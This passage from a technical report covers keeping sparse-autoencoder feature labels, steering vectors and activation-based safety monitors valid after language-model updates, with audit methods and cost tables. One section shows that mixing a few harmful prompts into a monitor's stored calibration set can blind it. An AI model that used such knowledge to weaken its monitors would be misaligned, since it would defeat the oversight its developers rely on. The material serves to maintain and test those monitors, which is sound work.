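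According to 20 of 21 dictionaries for the Pythia models, the unembedding matrix changed fastest between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the other put the fastest change in the next window. With its weights interpolated between neighbouring checkpoints, the joint dictionary for Pythia-160M also reconstructed eight new checkpoints nearly as well as the ones it was trained on. Interpolation works only between existing checkpoints, so a model update, which comes after the last one, needs a new fit.

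### What each method costs

The table below compares the three approaches for one update, assuming the developer already has an SAE for the old checkpoint. It uses the token budgets reported earlier for Pythia-410M and Mistral-7B, and Bayazit and colleagues' budget for the crosscoder.

| | Tokens run through a model | Numbering | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 5 to 15 million | old numbers | features that stay in place only because training was short |
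| Fresh SAE, matched to the old one | 300 million, plus 300 million for a second seed | new numbers, linked by matching | real features that one seed does not learn |
| Crosscoder for both checkpoints | 400 million at each, 800 million in total | new numbers, common to both checkpoints | a feature that starts firing on other tokens |

The gap is just as wide over a long series. A crosscoder for all 57 checkpoints of SAE-Track's Pythia-410M series would need about 23 billion model tokens at this budget, compared with 1.1 billion for the chain of warm starts and 17 billion for separate SAEs. It would also have to hold 57 encoders and 57 decoders in memory at once. A crosscoder also requires more labeling, because all its features need new labels, while features of a fresh SAE can reuse the labels of their matches if those labels pass a test.

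Checking a warm start with fresh SAEs takes about 40 times as many tokens as a 15-million-token warm start, so doing it after every update would cancel the saving. Doing it once for each kind of update, such as a round of safety training, would keep most of the saving. The developer would train two fresh SAEs with different seeds on the new checkpoint, match each to the warm-started SAE by firing pattern, and match them to each other for the baseline. All three comparisons must use the same tokens. The developer should report match rates separately for frequent and rare features, because rare features change least during a warm start and match least between seeds.

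## Whether earlier labels and analyses still hold after an update

A developer who carries an SAE over to a new checkpoint usually has more than labels to preserve. Someone may have used feature 4,217 to build a steering vector, traced its effects on later features, or set an alarm for when it fires strongly. These uses depend on different claims about the feature, and an update can make one claim false while the others stay true.

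### Four claims about one feature

A label describes the texts a feature fires on, but not what happens when someone amplifies the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two separately on Gemma 2. For each feature, the paper lists the 20 output tokens that its decoder column promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the listed tokens in the model's predictions after a neutral prompt.

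Confirming that an old label still fits a feature after an update doesn't confirm that its steering vector still works. Arad and colleagues studied a feature (9508 at layer 8) that fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about hair. Few features scored high on both. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a label predicts when a feature fires and how well a description predicts its effect on the output.

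After an update, one feature may no longer drive another as an earlier circuit analysis found, even if both still fire on the same tokens. Suppose feature A has the decoder column (1, 0), and feature B, in an SAE for a later layer, has the encoder row (0.8, 0.6). If the layers between them pass the activation on unchanged, one unit of A adds 0.8 to B's pre-activation. Fine-tuning then changes a layer in between so that it adds (−0.7, −0.4) for each unit of A. Each unit of A now reaches B as (0.3, −0.4) instead of (1, 0), and 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. A no longer drives B, although A has the same decoder column and fires on the same tokens. B may keep its old firing pattern if another feature now drives it.

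After a model update, a monitor's threshold can stop working as intended even if the monitor still ranks prompts about as well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested linear classifiers that use a model's activations to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, changed by at most 0.0058.

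If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold lies 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking of prompts stays the same. An SAE feature with a threshold is also a linear classifier, so an update can shift its scores in the same way.

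| Claim about feature 4,217 | How it can fail while the others hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on legal language | the model also starts using the direction for refusals | firing-pattern correlation, then blind re-scoring of the label |
| Amplifying it makes the text more legalistic | the direction moves, or later layers respond to it differently | decoder cosine after alignment, then repeated steering |
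| It drives feature B | a layer between the two changes | removing it on many prompts and measuring B |
| A strength above 4 is unusual | all strengths shift together | share of stored harmless prompts above 4 |

The first kind of failure probably explains part of the change in Gemma 2 2B, where base-model features began to fire on harmful instructions after fine-tuning while their columns stayed frozen.

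### Testing when a feature fires

To compare firing patterns, a developer runs the old checkpoint with the old SAE and the new checkpoint with the warm-started SAE on the same tokens, then correlates each feature's activation strengths across the two runs. How many features this can test depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A developer should report features that never fire as untested, since their labels may or may not still hold.

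A high correlation means that the old label describes the feature about as well as it did before. It doesn't protect a threshold, because doubling every strength leaves the correlation at 1. A low correlation doesn't prove that the label is wrong either. A "legal language" feature may lose French contracts and gain Spanish ones. For such features, the developer can test the label itself:

1. Collect passages on which the feature fires in the new checkpoint, from weak to strong, and passages on which it doesn't.
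2. Ask a scoring model which passages fit the old label. Mix in labels from randomly chosen other features, and don't reveal which label belongs to the feature.
3. Repeat this with passages from the old checkpoint.
4. Compare the three scores.

If the old label scores 0.85 on the old checkpoint and 0.60 on the new one, and random labels score 0.50, the label has lost most of its advantage over random labels. The old checkpoint's score is needed for comparison because many labels were never very accurate. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), the labels of 1,024 randomly chosen features from an ordinary SAE had a mean detection score of only 0.67.

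Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can score well on fuzzing if it names the right words but ignores their context. Detection exposes this problem, especially for common words. If a feature once fired on every use of "firm" and now fires only when the word means a company, the test passages should include other uses, such as "a firm mattress", or the old label will still score well. The most informative passages are those on which the feature fires in one checkpoint but not the other.

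Writing a new label and checking that it scores well is a weaker test of whether the old label still holds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment in which decoder columns started in random directions and each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. A warm-started feature may therefore have a high cosine similarity to its old column and a good new label even though its meaning has changed. Comparing the new label with the old one can reveal such a change.

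### Testing what a feature does

Comparing decoder columns needs no text and is the right first check for a steering vector. Directions can keep moving after a feature's meaning has settled, as they did during Pythia's pretraining, and putting old directions back into the finished model did about as much damage as deleting the features. But changes in the later layers don't show up in the cosine similarity between columns and can only be detected by steering.

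Checking whether a feature's label still holds takes more than one prompt, because a feature's effect on the output can vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Few features changed the output in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in copying or following a rule in the prompt had mostly scattered effects, as one would expect when the word to copy differs from prompt to prompt.

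Hoang and colleagues compared the SAE's reconstructions with and without the feature, so both had the same reconstruction error. This avoids the weakness of the pruning study, where that error probably obscured the effect of single features.

Suppose that amplifying feature 4,217 raises the probability of a refusal by an average of 0.4 in the old model and 0.2 in the new one. The standard deviation across prompts is 0.3 in each model. With one prompt per model, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.42, so it could easily be chance. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.042, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance.

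The interventions also have to be equally strong in both models. If activations in the new model are twice as long, adding the same vector has less effect simply because it is smaller relative to them. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. A developer can adjust the amplification in both models until this number matches, then compare what the outputs are about. The same procedure can test a circuit by comparing how strongly feature B activates instead of comparing outputs.

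### When the whole space rotates

Decoder cosines mislead if an update rotates all the activations together. For example, an SAE for a two-dimensional model might have a "legal language" feature along (1, 0) and a "cooking" feature along (0, 1), with encoder rows equal to the decoder columns. An update rotates the whole space by 60 degrees, so a contract that used to produce (3, 0) now produces (1.5, 2.6). If the warm-started SAE tracks the rotation perfectly, the legal column becomes (0.5, 0.87) and the cooking column becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Each column then has a cosine of only 0.5 with its old direction, even though its label still holds.

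Each column now has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its old version, but the legal feature still fires on the contract at 3, the cooking feature stays off, and both labels are as accurate as before. The old weights no longer work on the new activations. The old cooking row fires on the contract at 2.6, and adding the old legal column as a steering vector adds 0.5 units of legal language and removes 0.87 units of cooking.

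The Procrustes fit recovers this rotation. If four centred activations in the old model are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), the outer products of the new and old activations add up to a matrix M with rows (9, −6.93) and (15.59, 4). In the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, U is the rotation by 60 degrees, Σ has 18 and 8 on its diagonal, and V is the identity, so R = UVᵀ is the rotation that the update applied. The developer multiplies every old column by R before computing its cosine similarity with the new one.

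| Legal column after the update | Cosine, unaligned | Cosine, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Turned 60 degrees, with the space | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Turned only 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Turned 90 degrees | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Without alignment, the feature that did not rotate with the activation space looks the most stable, although it is one of the two that changed relative to the other features.

The rotation fit has to use activations, not the decoder columns of the old and new SAEs. A brief warm start leaves most columns near their old positions, so fitting to them would give almost no rotation however the model changed. The fit also needs many more tokens than the activations have dimensions (2,304 for Gemma 2 2B).

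Alignment has worked well for classifiers that need to rank texts correctly. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted a map from unlabelled activations and repaired all 111 damaged monitors he tried it on, though the bar was fairly low because a monitor only had to regain half its lost AUROC. Alignment is less dependable for thresholds. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false alarm rate after a Procrustes fit was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases.

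Resetting the threshold worked better. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model, moved the threshold so that 1% exceeded it, and got false-alarm rates between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target on average. This requires no new labels, only a trustworthy set of prompts. When they replaced 1% of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose so far that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

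### Auditing a sample of old labels

A developer can estimate what share of labels an update has made stale by scoring a random sample. If a share p of all labels is stale, the chance that none of 300 random labels fails is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. So if none fails, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of labels are stale. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, that could still be about 650 labels.

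If 15 of the 300 fail, the estimated failure rate is 5%. The 95% Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small proportions than the usual plus-or-minus formula, runs from 3.1% to 8.1%, or about 2,000 to 5,300 labels. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the interval's width, so 60 failures in 1,200 would give 3.9% to 6.4%.

These numbers assume a perfect test. Suppose the scoring model wrongly fails 3% of valid labels and catches only 80% of stale ones. If a fraction p of the labels is stale, the share that fails is 0.8 × p + 0.03 × (1 − p), so a failure rate of 5% implies that only 2.6% of labels are stale. The developer can estimate the 3% by scoring the same labels on the old checkpoint, where they should all pass. The 80% is harder to measure, but the developer can estimate it roughly by deliberately mislabeling some features.

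The sample also counts every feature equally, however often it fires. If the stale 5% includes many frequent features, a reader looking at the active features on a typical page will see wrong labels much more than 5% of the time. Sampling labels in proportion to how often their features fire estimates the error rate that reader would see.

### Features that need individual checks

Suppose 20 of the 65,536 features matter for safety, for example because they feed a monitor for deception. A random sample of 300 features has a 91% chance of including none of them. Even if all 20 labels were stale, they would make up only 0.03% of the dictionary, so an audit showing that at most 1% of labels are stale would not rule this out.

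An update may also damage these features much more than average. Duan trained four kinds of safety monitor on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 types of update. AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in 30% of the 2,520 cases, but the rate was 57% for monitors of private information and 8% for monitors of refusal. The rate also varied by type of update, from 1.9% (Wilson interval 1.2 to 3.1%) for quantisation, which stores the weights with lower precision, to 43% for LoRA fine-tuning.

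An update's purpose is a poor predictor of which monitors will break. Fine-tuning on privacy did the most harm to the privacy monitors, but fine-tuning on safety left the refusal monitors comparatively stable. Duan recovered most of the monitors' performance by retraining them on the updated models, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

Each safety-relevant feature therefore needs its own tests, on texts and in a format that resemble its actual use. It also needs more passages than a feature in a random audit does. A fall in a label's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 is only 1.6 standard errors with 100 passages per checkpoint, but more than five with 1,000.

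### Ways to limit drift

Developers can also restrict the warm start so that less changes, first by keeping the old training recipe. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) continued training SAEs for 25 million tokens with an added loss term, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE spliced in. This removed 20 to 50% of the increase in loss caused by splicing in the SAE, but benchmark scores for the features rose on some tasks and fell on others, even though the language model had not changed.

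Freezing the decoder and training only the encoder keeps every decoder direction unchanged, so the cosine similarity stays at 1 by construction. However, the SAE can't add directions the model has newly learned, and firing patterns can still change. Freezing the decoder could also greatly reduce accuracy. In the *Sanity Checks* experiments on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 160 active features explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% when its decoder was frozen at random directions. A decoder from the previous checkpoint should do much better than a random one, so this gap is close to a worst case.

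A milder option adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the old weights:

L_new = L + μ Σ ‖D_i − D_i,old‖²

where D_i is the decoder column of feature i and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Frequent features feel the penalty least. If the data pull a column towards its best new position with weight h, the column ends up a share h/(h + μ) of the way there. With μ = 10, a frequent feature with h = 100 moves 91% of the way, and a rare one with h = 1 moves 9%. Rare features already move too little in a brief warm start, and the penalty makes this worse.

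A cap on the angle applies the same limit to every feature. SAEs whose columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions (within 37 degrees) still explained 79% of the variance. But if the whole space has rotated by 60 degrees, both the cap and the penalty keep columns near directions that are now wrong, so the developer should rotate the old dictionary first.

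The third approach keeps all old features fixed and adds new ones. In SAE Boost, Koriagin and colleagues train a small second SAE to reproduce the old SAE's reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and add the two SAEs' outputs to get the final reconstruction. The new features get new numbers, so every old label stays attached to the same encoder row and decoder column. They tested it on Qwen2.5 7B by adding 1,024 features for a new kind of text, such as United Nations debates.

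| Method | Explained variance, general text | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE, unchanged | 0.72 | 0.69 | 50 |
| New features trained on the error | 0.72 | 0.77 | 50 |
| New features trained alongside frozen old ones | 0.72 | 0.77 | 52 |
| All features trained further | 0.52 | 0.85 | 81 |

Training all features further, which amounts to a warm start on the new texts alone, gave the best result on the debates but ruined the SAE for general text. A developer who warm-starts an SAE on conversations should therefore keep ordinary text in the training data.

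The experiment changed the text but not the language model, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of model updates. After an update, the frozen features may fire on new tokens, and adding features doesn't correct that. The second SAE also can't learn a feature for a new concept if the old features already reconstruct it by firing together, because there is no error left to learn from.

The method also needs many training tokens. Koriagin and colleagues used 1 billion for each kind of text, 200 times as many as the brief warm start for Mistral. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered the combined SAE's explained variance on general text by up to 31%. A developer could add another set of features at each update, since *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a chain in which each SAE learns the error left by the ones before it. But those SAEs have to run one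 after another, and the dictionary grows with every update.

### What relabelling costs

*Sanity Checks* gives a measured training time of about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card for an SAE trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. The SAE had 73,728 features. If an hour on that card costs $2, training costs $24. The earlier assumption of 10¹⁸ operations per dollar would have given less than $4, so it was too optimistic for this hardware by a factor of about seven. Labels still cost much more:

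| Work on an SAE with 73,728 features | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch, 500 million tokens | $24 |
| Warm start, 5 million tokens | $0.24 |
| Writing all labels, GPT-4o-mini | $12 to $16 |
| Writing all labels, GPT-4o | $210 to $260 |
| Writing and revising all labels with an agent, GPT-4o-mini | $440 |
| Scoring all labels, Llama 3.1 70B | $930 |
| Scoring all labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,600 |
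| Scoring 300 old labels on both checkpoints, Llama 3.1 70B | $8 |

The prices for writing labels come from *Semantic Regexes* (2025). The prices for scoring are the sum of the costs of fuzzing and detection, which Paulo and colleagues list separately. They found that Llama and Claude gave similar scores to the same labels, so the more expensive scorer is hard to justify. The agent from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* makes 13 language model calls per feature and costs 34 times as much as writing a label in one attempt.

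Older methods cost even more. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) reports spending $185.68 on labels for the features in a single figure. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the labels and predicted from each one how strongly the feature fires on each token.

For an SAE of this size, reusing old labels without testing them saves up to $950, while the warm start itself saves about $24. Testing can cost much less than scoring every label. Running both checkpoints over 10 million tokens costs about $1 and gives the firing-pattern correlation of every feature that fires often enough. If 10% of features have a low correlation, scoring their old labels on the new checkpoint costs about $93. For another $8, the developer can audit 300 labels from the remaining 90% to see whether the correlation missed any stale ones. Checking 20 safety-relevant labels individually, with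 1,000 passages per checkpoint, adds about $5.
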